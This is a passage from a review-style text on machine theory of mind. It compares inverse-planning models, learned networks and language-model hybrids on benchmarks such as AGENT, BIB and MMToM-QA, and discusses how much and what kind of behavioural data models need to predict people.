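Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, made 8,400 short 3D animations of a cube, cone or sphere moving towards objects. They arranged these into 3,360 trials. In each, the observer first watches the agent's usual behaviour and then sees it in a test video. There are four scenarios:

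- In *goal preferences*, the agent has always gone to the same one of two objects, and the observer should expect it to do so again, even if the objects have moved.
- In *action efficiency*, the agent has been jumping over a wall to reach an object. Once the wall is gone, it should go straight there.
- In *unobserved constraints*, the agent jumps behind a screen. When the screen falls, there should be something that made the jump necessary.
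- In *cost-reward trade-offs*, the agent climbs a medium wall for one object but gives up at a high one. For another object, it climbs a low wall but gives up at a medium one.

The last scenario requires a small calculation. If crossing the walls takes 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, the first object is worth between 2 and 3 units to the agent and the second between 1 and 2. The agent should therefore choose the first when both are equally easy to reach.

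Shu and colleagues recruited 300 people online to rate 240 of the test trials. The average surprise rating was always higher for the surprising video than for its partner. Individual raters put the two in the right order 91% of the time.

The inverse planner, called BIPaCK, rebuilds each scene in a physics engine, a program that simulates how objects move and collide. It considers many possible values for the agent's rewards and costs, plans the best path for each, and compares that with the path the agent took:

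P(path | rewards, costs, physics) = exp(−β × distance between the path and the planned path)

With β = 0.2, a path 5 units away from the plan gets 37% of the likelihood of a perfect match. BIPaCK uses the earlier videos to infer the probable rewards and costs. Its surprise score is the average distance between the test path and the paths it would plan under those rewards and costs.

The learned model, ToMnet-G, is a version of ToMnet that represents the scene as a graph, with a node for every agent, object and obstacle. It computes a character embedding from the earlier videos and predicts a path for the test. The surprise score is the difference between the predicted path and the real one.

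In the main comparison, both models received the exact position and size of everything in the scene. BIPaCK also started with a physics engine, a path planner, and the assumptions that agents pursue objects and weigh rewards against effort, though it still had to estimate quantities such as gravity, friction and the cost of moving. ToMnet-G had to learn all of this from 1,920 training trials, none of which contained a surprising video.

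Each scenario has two to five types of trial. The researchers tested the models on trial types used in training, on a type left out of training, and on a whole scenario left out. The table shows the percentage of pairs in the right order.

| Scenario | One person | ToMnet-G, familiar | ToMnet-G, new type | ToMnet-G, new scenario | BIPaCK, familiar | BIPaCK, new type | BIPaCK, new scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
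| Goal preferences | 95 | 84 | 75 | 71 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Action efficiency | 91 | 98 | 66 | 65 | 97 | 97 | 95 |
| Unobserved constraints | 92 | 89 | 69 | 73 | 90 | 86 | 87 |
| Cost-reward trade-offs | 87 | 89 | 48 | 75 | 95 | 94 | 92 |
| All | 91 | 90 | 65 | 71 | 96 | 94 | 94 |

ToMnet-G was about as accurate as a single person on familiar types of trial. On new types, its accuracy fell by 19 to 25 points, while BIPaCK's fell by only 2.

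Some of ToMnet-G's success on familiar trials came from a shortcut. In two types of preference trial, the less-liked object was behind the harder obstacle, so the agent always headed for the easier side. ToMnet-G scored 100% on both. On the other two types, where the obstacles were equal, it scored 57% and 67%. Shu and colleagues conclude that it was predicting the agent's choice from the obstacles instead of from the preferences the agent had shown.

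The same shortcut probably explains much of its 75% score on cost-reward trade-offs after training on the other three scenarios. It scored 95% when the harder obstacle was in front of the less-liked object, but 55% when both objects were equally easy to reach.

ToMnet-G did worst on the type of efficiency trial in which the surprising agent passes through a wall. After training on the other four efficiency types, it ordered only 5% of these pairs correctly, far below chance, so it nearly always rated the path through the wall as less surprising than the path around it. It had apparently learned that agents take direct routes, but not that walls stop them. BIPaCK scored 100%, but its physics engine had solid walls built in.

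BIPaCK did worst on trials with a small wall, scoring between 75% and 85%. Its estimate of the effort of jumping was wrong, so it predicted that the agent would walk around the wall. Across trial types, its accuracy had a correlation of 0.55 with people's accuracy, compared with 0.06 for ToMnet-G. These correlations are rough because there were only 13 trial types.

Shu and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate 3D reconstruction and a model of the physics will not always be available for real scenes. Whether a network could learn a simulator good enough for BIPaCK to use is an open question. They also say that training from scratch on their dataset alone will not work, and that a network needs either more built-in structure or other data. The comparison therefore shows how much the built-in knowledge helped when training data were limited, but not that a network could never acquire the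 same knowledge.

### A test based on infant studies

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) uses simpler scenes, with flat shapes moving around a grid seen from above, but its test trials differ more from the training data. The 28,000 training episodes teach separate skills, which the tests combine. For example, in one training set an agent crosses the grid to a single object, and in another it chooses between two objects right beside it. In the test, the observer must predict which of two distant objects the agent will cross the grid to reach.

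Before each test, the observer sees eight episodes of the agent's usual behaviour. The five sets of tasks check whether the observer recognises that an agent prefers an object rather than a place, that a different agent may have different preferences, and that an agent may settle for another object if it can't reach its favourite. They also check whether the observer recognises that an agent fetches a key only when it needs to open a barrier, and that agents move efficiently unless they have shown otherwise.

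Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks inspired by ToMnet. BC-MLP and BC-RNN predict the agent's next action, and Video-RNN predicts the next frame of the video. The team did not run an inverse planner because standard inverse reinforcement learning requires trying out policies in the environment, which the benchmark does not allow, and they thought a model like BIPaCK would need information the benchmark does not provide.

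A year later, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, supplied the missing parts by hand. Their model, HBToM, includes written rules for how agents move, pick things up and use keys. It assumes that agents choose actions by the usual Boltzmann rule, but infers β separately for each agent. Each agent also has its own probability of choosing each object as a goal. With an even prior over two objects, eight trips to the blue one raise the probability that the agent will choose it on the ninth to (1 + 8)/(2 + 8), or 90%. For a new agent, the probability returns to 50%. If the blue object is out of reach, the model removes it from the possible goals. Much of what the benchmark tests therefore corresponds to something the researchers built into the model.

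HBToM measures surprise in three ways: how much its estimate of the goal changes during the test, how much its estimate of β changes, and how improbable the movements are. It converts each measure into a plausibility between 0 and 1 and multiplies the three together.

Later researchers also designed better networks. Hein and Diepold's VT (2022) is a video transformer, which relates the frames of a video to one another. *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) describes IRENE, which represents each frame as a graph and uses a transformer to summarise the earlier episodes. IRENE takes the scene's layout from data files instead of pixels, so it also doesn't have to interpret images, but it has no planner. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each of the six models judged correctly.

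| Task | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN | VT | IRENE | HBToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Different agents | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Instrumental action | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 84.7 | 71.5 | 98.5 |
| Efficient action | 88.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 77.1 | 94.7 | 96.0 |
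| Efficient action: irrational agents only | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |

On the preference task, BC-RNN and Video-RNN did not use the agent's earlier choices and predicted that it would go to the closer object in about 70% of trials. BC-MLP scored below chance because it learned where the agent went instead of which object it chose. In the earlier episodes, the favourite object was always in roughly the same area, so when the objects changed places, BC-MLP predicted that the agent would return to the old area.

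No network did well on every task. VT learned preferences but did not tie them to particular agents. IRENE was the best network on three of the five task sets and much better than the others at distinguishing between agents, but it was at chance on the preference task. One possible reason for this difference is that the objects' positions varied widely in the task with different agents, so location was not a competing explanation for the agent's choices.

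Bortoletto and colleagues leave HBToM out of their comparison. They object that it uses a different definition of surprise, and that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trained its plausibility classifiers on synthetic data similar to the test set. That training does give HBToM an advantage, because the networks were never trained on examples of implausible behaviour. But each classifier has only two adjustable numbers, too few for HBToM to have learned the tasks from that training. A gap as large as 99.7% to 48.5% must come mainly from what the researchers built into the model.

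It is less clear how these scores compare with infants' expectations. Gandhi and colleagues took the correct answers from earlier experiments, most of which used richer displays such as live actors and puppets. They did not test infants on their own videos, and asked how readily people would see such plain shapes as agents. In 2023, Stojnić and colleagues collected infants' responses to a subset of the benchmark, and Bortoletto and colleagues report that IRENE's predictions agree with these responses on selected tasks. A high benchmark score does not necessarily mean that a model agrees with infants, because infants may not always respond as the designers expected.

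### When "expected" means efficient

In most of these tests, the expected video shows what a rational agent would do. Shu and colleagues define it as one in which the agent keeps pursuing the same goal, acts efficiently and maximises its rewards. BIPaCK assumes that agents choose the path with the greatest reward after subtracting the cost. The model and the labels therefore follow nearly the same rule, so there is little misspecification to cause errors. The results show that a correct assumption about the planner can replace much of the training data, but not whether the assumption is correct for people.

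Shu and colleagues give two reasons for building human expectations into the test. These expectations can help a machine learn from less data, and a machine that works with people needs to predict what they will find natural. The second reason makes sense for a robot that should avoid startling its owner. But predicting what an onlooker expects is different from predicting what a person will do, and people tend to expect others to be more rational than they really are.

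The benchmark from Gandhi and colleagues includes some irrational agents. They repeatedly follow a curved path to an object although nothing is in the way. Another inefficient path from such an agent in the test should be less surprising than the same path from an agent that has always been efficient. In earlier studies, infants who saw an agent behave inefficiently from the start formed no expectation about what it would do next. BC-RNN and Video-RNN scored close to chance because they predicted efficient movement from every agent. None of the four training tasks was specifically about inefficient agents, so training did little to teach the networks the difference.

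HBToM passes this test by lowering its estimate of β. In the small grid from the start, a step towards the bakery is worth 2 units more than any other step. An agent with β = 1 takes a particular wrong step with probability 0.10, and an agent with β = 0.1 takes it with probability 0.24. If an agent starts eight trips in a row with a wrong step, those steps alone favour β = 0.1 over β = 1 by about 1,300 to 1. The observer then assigns a higher probability to wrong steps.

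But a low β captures only that the agent is erratic, not which mistakes it tends to make. Suppose all eight wrong steps were to the north. The agent may have a habit of going north first, and if so, it will almost certainly do it again. An observer with β = 0.1 gives "north" a probability of only 24%, less than the 29% it gives "east", the efficient step. It would still pass the benchmark, which tests only whether another inefficient path is surprising, not whether the observer can predict which one the agent will take.

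A test of systematic bias would show an agent with a regular habit and then compare two inefficient paths, only one of which fits the habit. Learned models might do better than inverse planning on this test, since ToMnet learned the wall-following habits of its agents by itself.

The assumption of efficiency does not explain all of the networks' failures, however. In the preference task, efficiency alone does not determine which of two objects the agent goes to, so the observer has to predict the choice from what it has seen this agent do before, which is what a character embedding is for. Most of the networks could not do this when the test differed from their training. This weakness would matter just as much with irrational agents.

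### Language models in place of the hand-written parts

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that designing a model like theirs takes more work as environments become more realistic. Three methods from 2025 reduce this work by using a language model to produce the hypotheses, the likelihoods or both. They still use Bayes' rule for the inference. One is LAIP, the restaurant hybrid by Gelpí and colleagues.

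All three were tested on MMToM-QA, a set of 600 questions about 134 videos of a person looking for things in a simulated flat. Half the questions are about what the person believes and half about what they want. As with the food trucks, an observer has to infer both together. Human participants answered 93.0% of the questions correctly with video and text, and 82.5% with text alone.

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, keep a fixed structure and use the language model to estimate the probabilities of actions. For a goal g and a sequence of beliefs b, the calculation is

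P(g, b | actions) ∝ P(g) P(b₀) × Π π(aₜ | g, bₜ) P(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, sₜ)

The product runs over the time steps. At each step, π is the probability that a person with that goal and belief would take the observed action, and the other factor describes how the person's belief changes with what they see.

Large language models know a lot about households but are expensive to train further. The researchers therefore trained a small model on 1,000 simulated videos and used the change in its probabilities to correct a large model:

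π(a) ∝ π_large(a) × π_small, trained(a) / π_small, untrained(a)

Suppose the large model gives "open the cabinet" 60% and "open the fridge" 40%. The small model gave each 50% before training and gives them 80% and 20% afterwards, so their probabilities changed by factors of 1.6 and 0.4. The correction multiplies the large model's probabilities by these factors, and after rescaling the cabinet gets 86%.

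Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, leave more to the language model. It chooses which mental variables to include, proposes possible values for them and estimates all the probabilities. AutoToM begins with a simple model of the person's latest action. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds a variable such as a belief or a goal, or looks further back in time. It scores each model M by

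U = −H − α × (number of mental variables)

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty, and the second term is a penalty for complexity. In one of the paper's examples, a florist sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her noticing, and she starts arranging them. The first model leaves out her actions and gives a 50% probability that she believes the roses are fresh, which has an entropy of 0.69. Its two variables add a total penalty of 0.04, so the score is −0.73. If adding her goal and the fact that she is using the roses raised the probability to 95%, the entropy would fall to 0.20 and the penalty would rise to only 0.06. The larger model would then have a higher score, −0.26.

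AutoToM used GPT-4o for its estimates, so its comparison with GPT-4o answering directly shows the effect of the method with the same language model underneath. These are the percentages of correct answers on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o alone | Gemini 2.0 Pro alone | AutoToM with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi: short stories about false beliefs | 77.0 | 71.9 | 88.3 |
| BigToM: everyday stories | 82.4 | 86.3 | 86.9 |
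| MMToM-QA: searching a flat | 44.0 | 50.8 | 75.5 |
| MuMA-ToM: people interacting | 63.6 | 62.2 | 81.4 |
| Hi-ToM: beliefs about others' beliefs | 50.0 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Average | 63.4 | 65.8 | 80.9 |

AutoToM gained most on MMToM-QA, where the observer must track a long series of actions. On BigToM, Gemini 2.0 Pro did almost as well as AutoToM without any Bayesian calculation. AutoToM came within two points of a version whose variables the researchers chose by hand, so leaving the choice to the language model reduced accuracy only slightly. But it needs several calls to the language model for each question.

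LAIP improved on its own language model by an even larger margin on the goal questions of MMToM-QA. GPT-4 answered 34.0% correctly by itself and 67.5% as part of LAIP, while people answered 74.0% correctly. Much of the gain came from questions in which the person's belief has just changed. GPT-4 scored 2.7% on these questions and LAIP scored 80.4%. GPT-4's score was far worse than guessing, so it must have been making the same mistake almost every time. But when the person had a false belief, LAIP scored 46.6%, barely more than GPT-4's 42.7%, while people scored 76.7%.

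In ten versions of the restaurant task, Gelpí and colleagues also compared applying Bayes' rule in ordinary code with asking the language model to do the arithmetic. Some smaller models did much better with the code, but it made no difference for GPT-4o. With the code, the conclusions of all seven language models correlated with those of an exact Bayesian model, at 0.94 for GPT-4o, whereas none did without the method. The exact model assumes near-perfect rationality, in that diners almost always take the most efficient route to the restaurant they prefer among those they think are open. The researchers had no human answers for this task, so the correlations measure agreement with that assumption rather than with people's judgements.

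### Have reasoning models closed the gap?

Newer language models can write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which might make a separate Bayesian calculation unnecessary. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues included two such models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, in their comparison. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMToM-QA with text alone.

| | Beliefs | Goals | All |
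|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.0 | 74.0 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4 | 62.0 | 34.0 | 48.0 |
| o3-mini | 64.3 | 46.8 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 51.4 | 61.5 |
| Bayesian planner with Llama 3.1 405B | 82.7 | 72.9 | 77.8 |

DeepSeek-R1 closed almost half of the gap between GPT-4 and the Bayesian planner. It scored 45.0% on the questions about goals after a change of belief, compared with 2.7% for GPT-4.

The remaining gap of 16 points comes from training as well as Bayes' rule. The planner's small model had trained on videos from the same household simulator, and the reasoning models had not. With both video and text, the full planner scored 81.3%, compared with 69.4% when it used Llama 3.1 405B without the small model's correction, so the training contributed about 12 points. The training carried over to other settings, since accuracy stayed at about 80% when the researchers moved the scenes to places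 such as a medieval castle and outer space.

Both reasoning models date from early 2025, and their successors are far more capable, so the 16-point gap may since have narrowed or disappeared. MindZero, from 2026, suggests another way to close the gap, by training the language model itself to reach the conclusions of inverse planning in a single pass.

Higher scores on these benchmarks would not show that a model can infer the mental states of biased people. MMToM-QA uses a simulated person who searches sensibly for an assigned goal. With real people, the hybrids depend on the language model's estimates of how people act, and language models tend to overestimate human rationality.

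AutoToM has no good way to detect such an error because its score rewards certainty, not accuracy. If the language model doesn't account for the temptation of a nearby snack, AutoToM will soon assign a high probability to the person preferring snacks, and is then unlikely to try another explanation. It can add variables for goals, observations, beliefs and beliefs about other people, but none for a tendency to be tempted by whatever is nearby.

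## How much behavioural data is needed, and of what kind

The inverse planners in these benchmarks needed little training because their designers had already supplied most of what a network has to learn from behaviour. The amount of data needed to replace that knowledge can't be given as a single number, because data can be plentiful in several ways, and plenty of one kind rarely makes up for a lack of another. A dataset can include many agents, many actions by each agent, many kinds of situation, many examples of the particular situations the observer will meet later, or many labels for what the agents believed and wanted.

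### What each kind of data provides

Watching many agents teaches an observer how agents vary, and ToMnet stores this prior in its weights. Rare types require large samples. If 2% of people always take the longer, quieter street, a random sample of 50 people has a 36% chance of including none of them. The agents must also come from the population whose behaviour the observer will predict. Thomas and colleagues found that training a network on thousands of online participants did not prepare it to predict people in a laboratory.

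More observations of one agent give a more precise estimate of how that agent behaves. If someone chooses the meal 73% of the time, an estimate based on 20 choices is typically off by 10 percentage points, and one based on 2,000 choices by 1 point. An observer that has already learned from other people needs fewer observations. *How much data is needed for predictive models of consumer choice?* (Varghese, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used up to 42 product choices from each of 302 people. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, was more than 80% accurate with about 50 people and fewer than 20 choices from each, or at most 1,000 choices in all. A neural network needed only slightly more data. Accuracy levelled off at moderate sample sizes, so more choices of the same kind would have added little. The tiny recurrent networks of Ji-An and colleagues needed at least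 500 trials per subject because each network learned from only one subject.

Data from varied situations show which of a person's habits carry over from one situation to another. Ten thousand records of someone taking a snack on the spot would not show that the same person orders a meal in the morning. Collecting varied data takes a lot of work. The NOMIS Foundation's *AI that thinks like us* reports that researchers processed and standardised all 160 of Centaur's experiments by hand.

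Coverage means that the data include situations like those in which the observer will be used. A varied dataset can still lack coverage. For example, a year of walks past open shops, in every kind of weather, does not show what the walker does when a shop is closed.

Labels, such as the belief reports in ToMnet or the known rewards used by Shah and colleagues, connect behaviour to what an agent believes and wants. A reliable label can help distinguish between two explanations that predict identical behaviour, which more behavioural data cannot do.

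### Merging in front of another driver

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction), by Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), describes a simulated driving task in which the results depended on which situations the data covered. A robot car drives in the middle of three lanes, and two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. A simulated human driver follows in the middle or left lane. The robot does best to move left in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. Letting the human pass first is safe but slower. To choose the merge, the robot has to predict how the human will react to it.

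The simulated human plans five steps ahead to maximise a reward:

reward = θ · φ(positions, speeds, actions)

The list φ contains five features: closeness to the other car, closeness to the lane's edges, forward progress, harsh acceleration or steering, and leaving the road. The weights θ set how much each matters. The human also knows the robot's plan in advance, which Swamy and colleagues admit is a very strong assumption.

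They compared five ways for the robot to learn:

- The reward-based model assumes that the human maximises a reward of this form and learns only θ, by inverse reinforcement learning. Its data come from drives in which the robot kept a constant speed near the human.
- The off-policy black box is a neural network that predicts the human's plan from both cars' recent movements and the robot's intended plan. It learns from the same drives.
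- The on-policy black box uses the same kind of network, but alternates between training it and driving with it, and learns from the drives that result.
- The idealised black box also learns from drives in which the robot followed the best policy for dealing with this human.
- The model-free learner does not predict the human at all. It improves the robot's own policy by trial and error.

*Off-policy data* record what happens when the robot follows a policy other than the one it will use, while *on-policy data* record what happens when it follows its current policy. The idealised version assumes that the robot already has the best policy, in which case it would not need to learn. Swamy and colleagues included this version to test whether the right data would be enough, and suggest that recordings of people driving among other people might sometimes replace it.

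Before the comparison, the researchers trained the reward-based and black-box models on the human driving alone. They then trained each model five times at each data size and measured the reward the robot earned from difficult starting positions.

The reward-based model did better even before it had any interaction data, and it improved with data until the robot consistently merged in front. The off-policy and on-policy black boxes did not improve. The idealised black box did, but it needed about ten times as much data as the reward-based model. According to the paper's text, it eventually performed as well, but according to a caption, the robot still let the human pass first on average, so the idealised black box may not have caught up completely. The model-free learner used several orders of magnitude more data and never performed nearly as well.

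### Why more data did not help

After training on solo driving, the network and the reward-based model made very similar predictions, but their predictions changed differently when the robot changed its plan. In solo driving nobody reacts to anyone, so the network learned that the human's path hardly depends on the robot's. A robot planning with this network predicts that the human will keep coming, so it stays out of the way. The reward-based model learned from the same drives, but it included a term for avoiding other cars, with a nonzero weight. It therefore predicted that the human would brake for a merging car, although the training data contained no examples of this.

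In the constant-speed drives, the human reacted only mildly, and the off-policy black box could not extrapolate from a mild reaction to a strong one. The on-policy black box predicted that the human would not make room, so the robot never tried to merge in front, and the new data never showed the human making room. Another thousand drives of the same kind would have confirmed that prediction. To correct it, the robot needed *targeted exploration*, which means deliberately trying actions whose results would be informative, even if they look bad according to its current model. The idealised data already contained those results, so the robot did not have to find them.

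On-policy data normally help with a different problem, which is that prediction errors compound. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability ε at each step in familiar situations. Its first error leads into unfamiliar situations, where in the worst case it is wrong at every remaining step. Over T steps,

expected errors ≤ ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε × T(T + 1)/2

With ε = 1%, the limit is 0.55 errors over 10 steps and 2.1 over 20, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples it. Without compounding, it would be 0.1 and 0.2. Training the model on situations that the robot's own driving leads to reduces this growth, because those situations become familiar, but it cannot teach the model about situations that the robot avoids.

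The reward-based model had an advantage here that it would not always have, because the simulated human planned exactly as the model assumed and cared about exactly the features on the model's list. Swamy and colleagues point out that with a different starting point, and data without any sign of influence, the reward-based model would have failed in the same way as the black-box models.

### When the assumed planner is wrong

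The researchers then violated the assumption in eight ways. Three changed how the human plans: one driver has blind spots, one looks only one step ahead, and one swerves out of its lane if the robot turns slightly towards it. Three changed what the human cares about or can do: one driver has a different sense of how close is too close, one dislikes having cars in its blind spots, and one has half the usual limits on acceleration and steering. The last two were a panicking driver, which goes slowly and stops dead when another car comes within two car lengths behind it, and an aggressive driver, which tries to stay in front of the robot.

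With little data, the reward-based model did better against every kind of driver. The black-box models, now given data from good driving policies, caught up in most cases but never overtook it. This was surprising, because a flexible model should eventually overtake a rigid one that rests on a false assumption.

The explanation is partly that the robot's planner looked only a few steps ahead. The reward-based model predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down more than it did, and this error compensated for the planner's short horizon. Suppose the robot loses 8 points by merging in front of this driver and then gains 1 point per step. Over five steps the total is −3, so a robot with accurate predictions and a five-step horizon stays behind. Over 15 steps the total is +7, so merging is the better choice. If the robot wrongly predicts a loss of only 3 points, its five-step total is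 +2 and it merges.

In another environment, the two faults could just as easily have compounded each other. Swamy and colleagues expect black-box models to generally perform best, given enough data from the right situations. They also designed the task so that influencing the human would matter. In an earlier version, the robot came up behind a driver to make them move aside, and most wrong predictions led to the right plan anyway.

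The reward-based model also transferred better when the researchers trained both kinds of model on the original driver and tested them on the others. The task again helped the reward-based model, because the short-sighted, panicking and less agile drivers were all slower and so easier to merge in front of than the original driver. The black box predicted these drivers badly because their behaviour fell outside its training data.

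These scores measure how well the robot drove, and a robot can drive well around a person whose mental state it has inferred incorrectly. The reward-based model was useful with the aggressive driver but wrong about what that driver wanted. That error would count as a failure if the goal were to find out what someone wants.

### Letting a theory stand in for data

Swamy and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, so that assumptions do most of the work when data are scarce and a flexible model takes over as they accumulate. Researchers had already begun to do this for choices between gambles, using a psychological theory called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). According to BEAST, a person prefers gamble A to gamble B if

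[BEV(A) − BEV(B)] + [ST(A) − ST(B)] + e > 0

BEV is the person's best estimate of a gamble's expected value, and e is random error. ST is the value suggested by a few imagined outcomes, which reflect four tendencies: expecting the worst, treating all outcomes as equally likely, attending to whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, and avoiding probable regret.

Bourgin and colleagues used BEAST to predict how many people would choose each gamble in about 100,000 made-up pairs, then trained a network to reproduce these predictions. They continued training on the few human choices available, changing the weights only slightly at each step so that the network would retain what it had learned from BEAST.

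The 2015 prediction competition provided 90 pairs for training. On the test pairs, an ordinary neural network had a mean squared error of 0.0739, so its predicted percentages were typically off by 27 points. BEAST was off by about 10 points, and the pre-trained network by 7.

Pre-training on the theory helped less as human data accumulated. Bourgin and colleagues trained the same network on choices13k with and without this pre-training. With 1% of the training problems (about 100 pairs), the squared error was 0.016 with pre-training and 0.039 without it. With all of them (about 10,400 pairs), the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947. Pre-training therefore reduced the amount of human data the network needed, but barely changed its final error. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) includes a version of this method for gambles described in words, with 20,000 synthetic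 choices labelled by BEAST.

*More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) applied a similar method to how people form concepts. In one task, participants saw a few numbers produced by an unknown computer program and judged which other numbers the program might produce. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, for example, 20 seems likely and 53 does not. The researchers trained a network on 100,000 synthetic examples from a Bayesian model of the task, then on people's answers for 178 sets of numbers. The network's predictions for new sets correlated with people's answers at 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model and 0.54 for a network trained only on the human answers.

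The second stage, training on human answers, also corrected the theory. Given 66 and 78, the Bayesian model assigns a probability of 53% to "multiples of 6", a rule that people mostly miss. After this training, the network relied less on such rules and more on simple ones such as "even numbers". The dataset had more than 178 data points, because for each set the researchers compared predictions for every number from 1 to 100.

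A theory can also supply a model's inputs. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 competition with 210 pairs of gambles for training and 60 for testing. The winning entry, by Bourgin and four colleagues, used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its inputs were the description of the gambles, 13 features based on the mechanisms in the theory BEAST, and BEAST's own prediction.

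The organisers scored each model by the number of people whose choices, when averaged, would predict the next person's choice as well as the model did. Suppose 80% of people choose gamble A. Each person's choice then has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the average of n people's choices has an expected squared error of 0.16/n. A model with a squared error of 0.01 scores 16, because 0.16/16 = 0.01. The winner scored 23.7. The only entry that used no behavioural theory scored 15.2 and came sixteenth out of 20.

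With 210 problems, the winning machine learning model in this competition still depended on psychological theory for its inputs, although its algorithm was generic. A purely psychological model based on BEAST came second with 22.7, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Ho and Griffiths nevertheless cite the competition as a case in which fairly generic machine learning beat psychological theories.

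A prior also saves much less data if it is built from a poor theory. For gambles without feedback, BEAST alone was equivalent to data from 15.2 people, compared with 7.2 for a noisy version of prospect theory. Adding machine learning raised these figures only to 16.8 and 7.6.

The later paper by Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, calls the winning method BEAST-GB. It reports that BEAST-GB predicted more accurately on two large datasets than neural networks with extensive training data, and that it generalised well to new experimental contexts. This seems at odds with the vanishing benefit of pre-training. A possible explanation is that pre-training only sets the starting weights, which later training can overwrite, while BEAST-GB always receives the theory's prediction as an input.

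BEAST predicts people's choices without separating what they want from the mistakes they make. Borrowing from it lets an observer predict choices from fewer human examples, but the observer still lacks labels that separate the two.

### From a population to one person

All of these models predict how a group will choose. To help a particular person, an observer has to learn how that person differs from the group, usually from far fewer observations. Chess is convenient for studying this because online players leave long records of their games. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), McIlroy-Young and colleagues built models of single players on top of Maia, their skill-level network from *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). These models predicted a player's moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best Maia model for that player. They could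 also identify which of 400 players had played a sample of games, with near-perfect accuracy.

Few people leave such long records, so Maia4All, described in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), reduces what it has to learn about a new player. It first learns embeddings for a set of prototype players who have played many games. It then uses the prototypes whose play is most similar to the new player's to set a starting embedding, and adjusts this embedding to better predict the new player's own moves.

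Matching comes first because it is easier than predicting moves. Identifying one player among 400 takes fewer than nine bits of information, since 2⁹ is 512. Learning from nothing how someone plays in every kind of position takes far more. But the prototypes need about 2,500 games each, according to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), which is 100,000 decisions by one person at 40 moves per game. A player unlike any prototype would start from a misleading embedding and need more games to correct it.

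*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* objects that researchers mostly judge these models by how often they predict the player's move, which ignores how much a person's play varies. If a player chooses one move 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, a model that gives the first move a 60% probability and a model that gives it 99% will both be right 60% of the time, though only the first model matches how often the player chooses that move. *Learning to Imitate with Less* also reports perplexity, a measure based on the probability the model gives each move, which distinguishes the two.

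### States that rarely affect what people do

The table shows how much data the main studies used. The last column lists any beliefs or wants that the researchers gave the observer during training.

| Study | Agents | Behaviour | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabinowitz and colleagues (ToMnet) | 120 trained maze agents | 32 million training examples | Belief reports, in one set of experiments |
| Shah and colleagues | 12 simulated demonstrators | 8,000 policies for each | Rewards for 7,000 policies, or none |
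| Swamy and colleagues | 1 simulated driver and 8 variants | Ten times as much for the idealised black box as for the reward-based model | None |
| Shu and colleagues | Simulated shapes | 1,920 training trials | None |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Simulated shapes | 28,000 training episodes | None |
| Pan and colleagues | Up to 9,000 simulated subjects | 720 trials each | Hidden variables from the simulation |
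| Ji-An and colleagues (human tasks) | 3,889 people | 150 to 200 choices each | None |
| Peterson and colleagues | Online participants, about 16 per problem | 9,831 pairs of gambles | None |
| Zhu, Peterson and colleagues | 4,673 people | 20 games each | None |
| Binz and colleagues (Centaur) | About 60,000 people | More than 10 million choices | None |

Only studies of simulated agents had labels. The human datasets are large, but they also contain little data on each person. Centaur's ten million choices come to about 170 per participant, and a belief that affects one choice in a hundred would affect only one or two of those.

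Training on prediction does little to make a network represent such a belief. Suppose that representing it would raise the predicted probability of the person's action from 0.10 to 0.71 on the one occasion in a hundred when it matters. The loss on that occasion would fall by about 2, so the average loss would fall by only 0.02. With the information bottleneck that Rabinowitz and colleagues used, storing a fairly precise value in one dimension of the character embedding added a penalty of 0.038. Because this penalty is larger than the reduction in loss, training would discard the belief, and the network would still predict well.

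A model can predict behaviour accurately even when its data omit something that influenced that behaviour. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations* (2026) reports a test with simulated subjects who learned from rewards that changed over time. Networks that saw the subjects' choices but never the rewards still predicted better than four simple rules, such as one based on how often a subject repeats its last choice. The paper concludes that accurate prediction does not show that a model has recovered the mechanism behind the choices.

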